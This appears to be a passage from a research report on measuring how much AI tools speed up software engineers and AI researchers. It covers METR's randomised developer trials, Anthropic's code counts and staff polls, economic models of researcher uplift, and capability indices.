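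Developers listed the tasks before the coin flip, so its result could not influence what was on the list. Several earlier field studies counted lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and found more with AI. But AI can raise those counts by making code wordier or leading people to split one change into two. Other trials had fixed the task in advance but used an artificial one. In one, developers with AI were 56% faster at writing a very basic web server.

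In METR's trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), an uplift of about 0.84. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure adjusts for this.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they still thought it had cut their time by 20%, which would be an uplift of 1.25. So they overestimated the effect of AI on their speed by about half. Outside experts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting an average cut of 39% and 54 machine learning experts predicting an average of 38%.

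The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. But they were wrong about whether AI would speed them up or slow them down.

### Why the tools may have slowed people down

Becker and colleagues looked at 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The first is the developers' overoptimism, because someone who wrongly thinks a tool is saving time will keep using it. The developers also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and the slowdown seemed to be worse on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large and complex, and the AI often made stray edits in other parts of the code. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Finally,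 the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about each project, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay.

One participant maintains a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, and did nine tasks with AI and ten without. The AI agent repeatedly broke the project's conventions when it wrote tests, even though neighbouring folders contained plenty of examples. Another model kept adding a made-up constant to the code after the participant had corrected the mistake. A performance fix that the participant expected to take half an hour took more than four hours. The participant found it more fun to have the agent do all the repetitive work than to type out similar code, but doubted that it was any faster.

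The evidence on nine other explanations was unclear. For example, developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, which might mean they did more thorough work, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Some developers may have accepted slower work because it took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. METR found little support for the remaining six explanations, which included outdated models and an unfamiliar editor.

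The trial had only 16 developers, so none of these explanations is secure. A second participant received a personal estimate ranging from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup, so the trial provides almost no information about any one person. Becker and colleagues also say they didn't show that AI slows down most developers, or that later models wouldn't speed up the developers in the trial. They thought AI might already be producing large gains on small new projects.

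### The follow-up and the people who refused

METR began a second trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported on it the following February. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent uplift |
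|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

METR (2026) gives its two follow-up results as speedups of "-18%" and "-4%". The minus sign means that tasks took less time, but some later accounts have misreported the results as slowdowns. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

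METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. When developers submitted a task, there was a 50% chance they would have to do it without AI. In early 2025, that was a small inconvenience. By the end of the year, some developers expected AI to save them many hours on certain tasks, and between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

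An example shows how this lowers the estimate. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each. The developer keeps three of those four out of the trial.

| Tasks | Total hours without AI | Total hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 | 14 | 30% |
| The seven submitted | 14 | 12.5 | 11% |

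The coin flip still gives a fair comparison for the seven tasks that the developer submits, but the measured saving is now 11%, compared with 30% across the developer's full list. Developers who expect large savings on nearly everything may not join at all, which can lower the estimate in the same way because the trial then includes none of their tasks.

Refusing after the coin flip causes a different problem, because the two groups of tasks are then no longer comparable, as random assignment was meant to make them. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Tasks had also become harder to time, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. If someone spends an hour supervising two agents and records an hour for each task, METR's data will show two hours of work.

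METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models speed developers up materially. That seems likely, but the trial doesn't show by how much. METR believes the missing people and tasks are a minority, which limits the bias, though they may include the heaviest users of AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so some developers may have refused because of the lower pay.

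The refusals show that developers liked working with AI and expected it to help. This is weaker evidence of a speedup than it looks, because developers in the first trial also expected AI to help and were slower with it.

METR has considered six ways forward:

- shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay
- data from developers' ordinary work, such as transcripts of their sessions with agents
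- better questionnaires
- experiments in which everyone gets the same fixed task
- tests of what agents can do alone
- assigning whole developers, rather than single tasks, to work with or without AI

Randomising by developer instead of by task would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit for randomisation. However, even fewer developers would agree to give up AI for all their work, and the estimate would be noisier.

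### What people report instead

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked how much AI had changed the speed and the value of their work, and it put the value question in three ways. In one version, respondents estimated how many months last month's work would have taken without AI, if the result had to be equally valuable. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, all working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the version.

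Respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. METR's first trial, under way that month, found an uplift of 0.84. The respondents were different people doing different work, so 1.3 could be right for them. But if they overestimated by the same factor as the developers in the trial, their 2x for March 2026 would be about 1.3x. There is no good reason to think the error has stayed the same size. Every survey of this kind has this problem, because only a trial can measure the error and the trials have become unreliable.

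METR found other reasons to doubt the results. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents put their gain at 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may not be typical.

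The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the employer gets most of the benefit. It suggests asking respondents what payment they would need to go without AI for a month, then actually removing access for some of them, which would give respondents a reason to answer carefully.

Researchers can also estimate uplift from transcripts. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its technical staff to estimate that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had cut the time they needed by a factor of about 1.5 to 13 on the tasks where they used it in January 2026. This is a soft upper limit on their real uplift, because it covers only tasks they chose to give to AI, and many of those may not have been worth much.

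### Trials that measure more than one task

A developer who uses AI to finish a task quickly may do worse on the next one. In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI and some without. PPC Land reported that those with AI finished only marginally faster and averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had just used, compared with 67% for the others. People who asked the AI for explanations, instead of having it do the work, didn't show the same loss.

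*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested people on a coding task and then on extending their code. Those with coding agents did better on the first task, but they understood their code much less well and did little better at extending it. A trial that measures only one task could therefore overstate the long-run gain, while the refusals in METR's follow-up tend to make the estimate too low. The loss of understanding would matter less if agents could also extend the code.

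In the largest recent trial, a notice from MIT invited social scientists, from third-year doctoral students to full professors, to take part, and half were offered two months of Claude Code on accounts donated by Anthropic. The 400 who got access had not already adopted coding agents. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that after six months they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

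The trial measured the effect of offering a tool, and the offer changed people's habits only moderately. For example, 42% of those with access used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The effect on people who changed how they worked because of the offer could therefore be much larger than 14%. Six months is a short time to produce a research paper, so some of the extra projects may still become papers.

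Even so, the trial is a useful check on comparisons between people who choose AI and people who don't. In the survey that preceded it, Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), researchers who already used coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers than others in the same discipline and career stage. In the trial, giving agents to new users had no such effect within six months. Longer experience with the tools could account for some of the difference, but productive researchers were probably also quicker to adopt them.

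More projects without more papers is roughly what Amdahl's law would predict if AI helps only with the analysis. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found something similar when they compared 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but output of finished software rose less. With agents, code review was the bottleneck, as reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. This wasn't a randomised trial, but it covers a whole team's work, which METR's trials could not.

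### What these trials can show about AI research

METR's first trial showed that experienced people can be badly wrong about whether AI is speeding them up, even after weeks of using it on their own work. It also showed that AI gave no gain on short tasks in large, familiar projects in early 2025. Most of the experts METR asked had wrongly forecast a big gain for the developers in the trial.

We can infer little from this trial about the pace of AI research. The tasks were short pieces of programming and didn't include design discussions or reviewing other people's code. Nobody in the trial was choosing which experiment to run or waiting for computing power. We also can't tell from the trial whether engineers at AI companies get more or less from AI than these developers did. They may get more because they can have newer models and some of them work on small, new pieces of code. But they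 may get less on delicate training code, where a mistake is expensive.

The tools also changed faster than METR could publish. Developers started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex during 2025, after most of the work in the first trial was done. Trials get more expensive as the tools improve. If AI cuts a 20-hour task to two hours, METR has to pay for 18 extra hours each time such a task is randomly assigned to be done without AI.

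The follow-up does little to distinguish between the three views of what comes next. The interval for the returning developers runs from an uplift of about 0.9 to 1.6, and under all three views uplift should fall in that range while AI does little of the work unsupervised. The change between the two trials is a bit more informative. Taken at face value, uplift rose from 0.84 to 1.22 in under a year, and the two intervals overlap only for slowdowns of between 2% and 9%. This is evidence against the idea that the tools had stopped improving, though few people believed that. It isn't a reliable measure of the growth rate, because the pay and the mix of tasks changed along with the models.

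### A trial that would separate the views better

A better experiment would take place inside an AI laboratory and compare the newest model with the previous one. Each time a new model was ready for internal use, the laboratory would give it to a random half of its research teams immediately and to the rest two months later. Nobody would have to work without AI, so far fewer people should refuse to take part. The laboratory would assign whole teams because colleagues share code, and work done with the new model would otherwise reach teammates who didn't have it yet.

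A US export control directive came close to creating this in June 2026, when it cut off all access to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had stayed on the older Opus 4.8. Having Fable 5 raised the share of developers' pull requests that were merged within a week by only 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The developers who lost access also didn't open fewer pull requests during the suspension.

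This is some evidence that one new model makes little difference to ordinary coding, but the measure was poor. Developers were already merging about 93% of their pull requests before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for improvement. In a sample that Hua checked, developers had merged their own pull requests in 95% of cases, usually without anyone else's approval. They also had Fable 5 for only three days before losing it, so they had little time to change how they worked.

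The laboratory would therefore need to choose a better outcome measure in advance. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity or related things in the research on AI coding assistants, so a laboratory that chose afterwards could easily pick a flattering one. Senior researchers could judge each team's results without knowing which model the team had used. For teams that work on training methods, the laboratory could measure how much their changes reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance.

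Such a trial would measure the step from one model to the next. In the invented histories used earlier to compare the three views, the first step is 1.6 on every path, but the next is 5 on the abrupt path, about 1.6 on the smooth path and 1.25 on the bottleneck path. A single trial could easily fall on the first step and fail to distinguish the views, so the laboratory would have to repeat it with each major model. It would also need to track the automated share of the work each time, because a small step means little if the new model hasn't increased that share.

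The number of teams would limit what the trial could detect. Suppose two similar teams' output over two months typically differs by around 40%. Under the usual statistical standards, the trial would then need about 80 teams to distinguish a step of 1.6 from one of 1.25. Detecting a gain of 10% would take about 550 teams, more than any laboratory is likely to have. But detecting a small step is less urgent, and the laboratory could combine results from several models.

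Each team should have a fixed compute allowance. Otherwise, teams with the new model might run more experiments and take compute from the others, and the comparison would exaggerate the gain to the laboratory as a whole. The laboratory could also give a larger allowance to a random half of the teams in each group. If the new model helped only the teams with extra compute, scarce compute would be limiting the gains from better AI. If it helped teams with and without extra compute about equally, something else would have to be the limit, such as the work that people still do themselves.

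## Code counts and staff surveys from AI companies

Trials have become hard to run because developers are reluctant to work without AI, so much of the recent evidence comes from AI companies' own records and staff surveys. Anthropic has published both kinds of data. Some of the figures are very large, but a 45-fold rise in code translates into a smaller increase in research output.

### What Anthropic counted

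Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* gives code counts for the first half of the year and the result of a staff poll. Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports later code counts from the company's stock market prospectus. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes a September estimate of how much of Anthropic's AI research its model Claude leads.

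| Period | Figure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 4x output, the median estimate of 130 research staff | The same people with no AI |
| April to June 2026 | 8x code per person per day | 2024 |
| May 2026 | Claude wrote over 80% of merged code | Low single digits before February 2025 |
| July to September 2026 | Over 45x code per engineer per day | 2024 |
| August 2026 | Claude led about 26% of AI research work | Under 1% in February 2026 |
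| September 2026 | Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions | No baseline given |

Merging code means accepting it into the shared version. In one place Anthropic gives the baseline for the 8x figure as 2021–2025 rather than 2024. The difference probably matters little, because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb only during 2025. It matters more whether 8x describes a typical engineer, as the post says, or the average over everyone who contributed code, as Kwa reads it. A few people running dozens of agents could raise the average substantially without changing what most engineers do.

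The share of code that Claude writes is the least informative of these figures, partly because it depends so much on what one counts. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of the lines Anthropic merged. The share was probably closer to 90% if one counts all code that was at all useful, including scripts run once and thrown away.

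The share of code written by AI also doesn't show how much total output has grown. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people generate a lot of low-value code with little effort. A reader replied that this would require a large drop in the quality of merged code, and expected at least a fourfold gain.

The autumn figures seem inconsistent. If each engineer contributed 45 times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 90% of it, the other 10% would be 4.5 times an engineer's whole output in 2024. Engineers who mostly direct and review Claude are surely not typing that much. Even if they still typed as much as in 2024, Claude's share would be about 98%. Anthropic's explanation of its earlier figure probably accounts for the difference. The lines it didn't attribute to Claude included automatically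 generated files, and its tracking missed some of Claude's work. Claude's share is therefore close to its maximum and will hardly change even if output doubles again.

### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Kwa's METR note from July 2026 is the most careful attempt to work out what the 8x implies for research. It starts with the case in which the elasticity of substitution σ is 1, where researchers keep dividing their time between code and everything else as they did before AI. If f is the share of time that used to go to coding, and M is the multiple by which code output has risen, researcher uplift is

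U = M^f

Kwa sets f at one half, roughly the median of the values people said were reasonable. That gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, assuming AI helps only with code.

At other values of σ, people move their time around, so total code no longer rises by the same factor as code per hour. If s is the speedup per hour of coding, then

M = s^σ / U^(σ−1)

Combining this with Kwa's formula for uplift gives a value of s and U for each σ. One might expect the answer to vary a great deal, since the benefit of extra code depends on how well it makes up for a lack of other work. With M at 8, it hardly varies:

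| σ | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07 |

Suppose a researcher used to code for 20 hours of a 40-hour week. If σ is 0.5, extra code is not worth much to her without extra thinking, so she cuts her coding to about seven hours. She could produce eight times as much code in that time only if AI made her 23 times as fast, and her gain comes largely from the 13 hours she has freed. If σ is 2, code replaces other work well, so she codes for 33 hours and needs to be only 4.8 times as fast to produce the same amount. Her overall gain is nearly the same in both cases, because AI speeds up her coding more in the first but extra code is more useful to her in the second.

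They come out so close partly by luck. Near σ = 1, the change in the logarithm of uplift is approximately

f(1 − f) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The bracket is zero when ln M is 2, which means M is about 7.4. Anthropic's figure happened to be 8.

The estimate is much less robust to f, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. At σ = 1, 8x code gives an uplift of 1.9 if that share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa says that a more thorough analysis should vary it. The share is a simpler quantity than an elasticity of substitution, and Anthropic could probably estimate it from how its researchers worked in 2024.

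### Why fixed proportions don't fit

Under Amdahl's law, where σ is zero, no coding speedup could produce eight times as much useful code. If AI made coding instantaneous, the researcher would have forty hours for other work instead of twenty, so she could do twice as much of it. Each unit of code needs a matching unit of other work, so she could use at most twice as much code.

Kwa infers that σ is at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean that coding is more than 23 times as fast per hour and that people at Anthropic spend less than 17% of their time on it. Kwa finds both implausible.

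If the same elasticity held across all research tasks, it would soften the abrupt path without removing it. Take the earlier example in which AI does its share of the work 100 times faster than people:

| Automated share | Uplift, σ = 0 | Uplift, σ = 0.5 | Uplift, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 28 | 63 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At σ = 0.5, most of the gain still comes after AI has taken over nine tenths of the work. But uplift is already 3.3 when AI has taken over half, so Amdahl's law stops being able to explain small uplift figures at an earlier stage of automation.

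Inferring one elasticity from the other is a big step, though. Kwa's σ measures how well code makes up for a shortage of everything else a researcher does. That other work includes a lot of email, so choosing which experiment to run may be much harder to replace than the average non-coding hour. Neither elasticity measures how well labour makes up for a shortage of compute.

Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly and concludes that the tasks can't be strict complements. Someone confident that they are strict complements could instead conclude that researchers are producing code they don't need. With f at one half, at least six of every eight lines would be surplus. The bound on σ therefore depends on whether the extra code is useful.

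### Wordy code, useless code and enjoyable code

Kwa lists three reasons why eight times as many lines might not mean eight times as much useful code. The first is that AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers did some tasks with AI and some without, and their finished changes contained between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing 8 by a middle value of 1.83 gives about 4.4, which lowers the estimated researcher uplift to around 2.

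Kwa doubts that verbosity accounts for more than a factor of about two in the increase. Output per person was already 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI wrote most of the code. It rose to 5.8 and then 8.0 times that level over the next two quarters, though the newer models didn't seem much wordier than the older ones. The argument is reasonable, but Kwa also notes that people who produce code very fast may stop reading it, and that code tends to get longer when nobody reads it.

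The second reason is that people now write code they wouldn't have bothered to write before. METR staff have built a tool for drawing how a project's tasks depend on one another, and have redone a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic wouldn't have assigned anyone to the fixes for that long, so they didn't save it four years of labour, even if they were well worth making.

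If people spend their time sensibly, such code must have some minimum value. Someone who spends an hour producing code that would once have taken 25 hours must think it worth at least an hour of normal work, so each of those 25 hours is worth at least 4% of a normal hour. Kwa says most people at METR get less than a 25-fold speedup on this kind of code, so the minimum is somewhat higher for them.

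The third reason is that people don't always choose sensibly. They may code with agents because it is fun, convenient or company policy. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, which removes the most obvious incentive, but engineers at a company that publishes the count still know that it is being tracked. Much of the new code may also be for commercial products, so it could be good code and still do nothing for research.

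Kwa's more detailed model partly addresses this by separating low-stakes code from high-stakes code, where AI helps much less. If low-stakes code took half of coding time before AI, the 8x figure would require people to be 23 times as fast at low-stakes code and only 2.8 times as fast at high-stakes code. Researcher uplift would then be 2.5, and it ranges from 2.3 to 2.7 across the splits Kwa considers plausible.

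Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 and thinks that an uplift below 2 would require very large effects from one or more of the three problems. Others at METR disagree, and moderate effects from several of the problems can together bring uplift below 2. If AI code is 1.83 times as wordy and half of what remains after adjusting for that is useless, useful code has risen by a factor of 2.2, and uplift at σ = 1 is 1.5.

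On the other hand, the calculation assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the original estimate of 2.8 would become 3.2. Some errors make the estimate too high and others make it too low, and only Anthropic has the data to measure them. It could, for instance, remove the unneeded lines from samples of old and new code and compare how much is left.

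### Forty-five times the code

Three months after the 8x, the figure was over 45x, and the coincidence that made Kwa's estimate so stable is gone. Keeping f at one half, the same formulas give:

| σ | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift | Research speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 550x | 4% | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 45x | 50% | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 23x | 96% | 12.2 | 4.0 |

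By the small-change formula above, uplift is about forty times as sensitive to σ at M = 45 as at M = 8. The last column applies Greenblatt's rule, which raises researcher uplift to the power 0.55, with experiment compute unchanged. For comparison, the uplift of 2.8 that Kwa derives from the 8x gives a research speedup of 1.8, or from 1.4 to 2.1 with the other labour exponents Greenblatt finds somewhat plausible.

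The first and last rows describe strange situations. Engineers in the first row code for an hour and a half a week at 550 times their old speed, while those in the last spend almost all their time coding. If people at Anthropic still spent at least 17% of their time coding, including directing and reviewing agents, σ would have to be at least about 0.7 and researcher uplift at least 4.8.

But this takes the 45x at face value, and there is good reason to doubt it. Output per person rose by a factor of 2.3 in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.4 in the second, while going from 8x to 45x in the third would mean a factor of 5.6. Output may really have jumped, for example because large numbers of agents started running unattended, but the counting method may also have changed. The earlier figure was for merged lines, averaged over everyone who had contributed code in the past twelve months. The later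 one is per engineer, and Montoro points out that Anthropic doesn't define a contribution.

Whatever the cause, extra lines are probably worth less at 45x than at 8x. At σ = 1, the two figures would imply the same uplift if 82% of the newer code were useless. Even that much useless code might go unnoticed, because engineers can't read 45 times as much code as before. The 45x figure is better evidence that Anthropic has changed how it writes software than that its researchers became much more productive over the summer.

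### The poll that found a fourfold gain

In the March 2026 poll, the median respondent estimated producing around four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as with no AI. Staff were asked to consider the kinds of project they would have been working on anyway. This wording should exclude most work like the 800 fixes, so the 4x figure is better defined than a general impression of speed. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

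It is hard to say how much lower. The developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated the effect of AI by about 50%. If Anthropic's researchers did the same, the correct figure would be 2.7x instead of 4x, which is close to Kwa's estimate. But their error could be larger or smaller than that of METR's developers.

The 4x first appeared in April in the model's system card, the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. The card didn't explain the question, and Greenblatt complains about this at length in his reply for Redwood Research, because the answer would matter so much if it were true. He takes the 4x as a claim about serial labour acceleration. His own low-confidence guess for that was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. His impression was that reasonably informed people at Anthropic were also closer to 1.5x than 4x.

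If Greenblatt came to believe the 4x uplift figure, his median for AI that fully automates coding would move from four years away to about 1.3, and his median for AI that matches people at AI research as a whole would move from five years to 2.5. In a footnote, he says little of this change would come from the uplift speeding up progress. Almost all of it would come from learning that AI is already much closer to automating research than he had thought.

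The poll is therefore mainly evidence about when full automation will come. If researcher uplift really is 4x, that would also count against versions of the lasting bottleneck in which uplift levels off at 2x or 3x. But it wouldn't show whether the research speedup will multiply within a year of full automation or settle at a slightly higher level after five years.

Greenblatt's argument is consistent with the earlier one that small figures should change few minds. A reading of 1.5x in spring 2026 was likely whether full automation was two or ten years away, so it would have been weak evidence either way. A reading of 4x was much more likely if automation was near. He also expected some people at Anthropic to lengthen their timelines if a good measurement came out lower than they thought.

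### Why Anthropic said "well short of" a doubling

The same April system card put the acceleration from AI "well short of" a sustained doubling in the overall pace of Anthropic's progress, and attributed most of it to engineering rather than research judgment. At first sight a company can't have staff who are four times as productive and also fall well short of doubling its pace. It can, because compute matters too. By Greenblatt's conversion, a researcher uplift of 4 means a pace of only about 1.75, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 5.3. (Kwa gives 3.5, but this is what it takes to double software progress alone.)

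A pace of 1.75 isn't far short of 2, but Anthropic estimated that a doubling would require roughly ten times the uplift it observed. If it observed 4x, it would need 40x. In Greenblatt's formula, a 40-fold uplift doubles the pace only if the exponent on labour is about 0.25, slightly below the lowest value he finds plausible. So either Anthropic thinks compute is a tighter limit on its research than Greenblatt thinks it is, or it interpreted the 4x differently. He suspects that the poll mostly captured a vague impression. Anthropic hasn't published the method behind its estimate, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

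Anthropic judged in its August risk report that research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported that by early November the company considered itself close to its threshold for dramatically faster progress. A week later, just after METR estimated that the pace had already doubled, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

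Kwa finds even a speedup below the threshold alarming, because the threshold counts only the part of the acceleration that AI causes. Compute for AI research is roughly tripling each year. Suppose it grows eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5. By Greenblatt's rule, research would then be about five times as fast, with AI responsible for only a factor of two. Harder problems would absorb some of that speedup, but a company could still accelerate a great deal before reaching such a threshold.

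### A survey with the opposite bias

Anthropic had used a smaller staff survey in February 2026 to argue that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't automate research. The company asked 16 people whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk.

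The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%, so all 16 people could have chosen it while believing there was a 40% chance. Anthropic told staff in the survey's title and opening lines that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five respondents initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a no.

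METR agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use. It recommended giving the staff survey a larger sample and neutral wording, and letting respondents answer with any percentage. It also suggested tracking measures that don't depend on staff opinion, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs.

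The criticisms don't apply directly to the later poll of 130 people, which asked about output rather than replacement. The two surveys were probably biased in opposite directions. The first encouraged staff to understate the model's abilities, while the later one relied on people's estimates of their own gains from AI, which tend to be too high. Averaging the results wouldn't help, because the surveys measured different things.

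METR also criticised the reasoning behind the first survey, because showing that AI can't fully automate research doesn't show that it can't accelerate research dramatically. AI might do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction. If choosing the direction used to take a tenth of researchers' time, the uplift could be tenfold even if research tasks had to be done in strictly fixed proportions. Someone who expects smooth acceleration would never expect a moment when such a survey flips from no to yes, so repeated noes give them no reason to change their mind.

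### The share of research that Claude leads

Heavy use of AI doesn't favour any of the three views, because nearly everyone who thought about it would have expected an AI company to be writing most of its code with AI by late 2026. That includes people who think research will soon hit a lasting bottleneck. Large counts of lines of code don't favour any view either, for the same reason. Claude's share of research work is more useful evidence, because the views differ on how uplift should change as that share grows.

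Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure to give outsiders some idea of how far AI is building its own successors. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its work records for July 2026. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken it over, on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, meaning it did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. It at least collaborated on over 90% of the work and did none with full autonomy.

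The 90% figure helps explain how an automated share of 26% could accompany a large uplift, even though under fixed proportions automating 26% of the work would by itself give an uplift of at most 1.35. Suppose the 26% takes no human time, AI gives no help with 10% of the work, and it speeds up the remaining 64%. Under fixed proportions, people would have to do that 64% about 2.5 times as fast as before for researcher uplift to reach Kwa's 2.8, and 4.3 times as fast for it to reach 4. Neither figure is absurd for work that people do alongside an agent, but Anthropic's ratings don't include speed.

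The 26% figure may also be the wrong input for Amdahl's law. The law uses each task's share of total time before AI, but Anthropic weighted its tasks by staff time, apparently at current levels. Work that Claude leads takes less staff time than it used to, so its share looks smaller than it was. Staff now spend 26 of every 100 hours on work that Claude leads. If that work once took twice as long and the rest hasn't changed, it was 52 hours out of 126, or 41%. If it once took ten times as long, it was 260 hours out of 334, or 78%, and researcher uplift is already 3.3 even without substitution. Some of those 260 hours would be work that nobody would have done without AI, so the true figures would be lower.

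The share of tasks led by AI rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but this measure exaggerates sudden changes because a task counts for nothing until AI leads it and then counts in full. If AI had been improving steadily at hundreds of similar tasks, it could have started leading many of them in the same few months without any jump in what researchers got done. Claude already collaborates on most of the remaining tasks, so the share could climb quickly again in 2027, even if people stay just as busy with the parts they haven't handed over.

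Data on how researchers spend their time would be more revealing, and Anthropic could collect it without taking AI away from anybody. If coding, including supervising agents, has fallen to a few hours a week while useful code has multiplied, code is a poor substitute for the rest of research. The large gains would then have to wait until AI could do the rest too, as people who expect abrupt acceleration think. If coding still takes half the week or more, code substitutes more easily for other research work, and more of the gain should already be visible, as it would be with smooth acceleration. That wouldn't follow if researchers code so much because they enjoy it.

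## Measuring the pace of progress directly

Timing people on tasks and counting their code don't directly measure how quickly models improve, which is the question in dispute. Engineers can write eight times as much code for experiments that then wait weeks for computing power. The pace of capability progress already reflects such losses, so measuring it avoids having to guess how wordy the new code is or how well it makes up for a lack of thinking. But models improve for many reasons at once, so anyone who measures a faster pace still has to work out how much of the increase AI caused.

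### How an index puts models on one scale

A single benchmark can't track the pace for long. Models fail almost every question on a hard new test and, often within two years, pass almost every one. An index gets around this by combining many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI maintains, covered 37 benchmarks in spring 2026, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* In essence, Epoch gives each model an ability C, gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and assumes that the model's score on the benchmark will be

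score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

It then looks for the values that best fit all the available scores. Two models don't need to have taken the same tests, as long as other models link those tests.

When a = 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one point above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two points above scores 88%. Near the maximum score, going from 98% to 99% raises estimated ability as much as going from 50% to 67%, so a few badly written questions can noticeably shift the estimate for a strong model. METR warns that scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to the maximum.

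The scores determine the order of the models much better than the distances between them. Assuming that hard tasks are spread more widely stretches the upper end of the scale, which makes recent models look further apart and recent progress look faster. The stretched scale may fit the scores just as well. A claim that the pace of progress has doubled relies on these distances, so it depends on this assumption.

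### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

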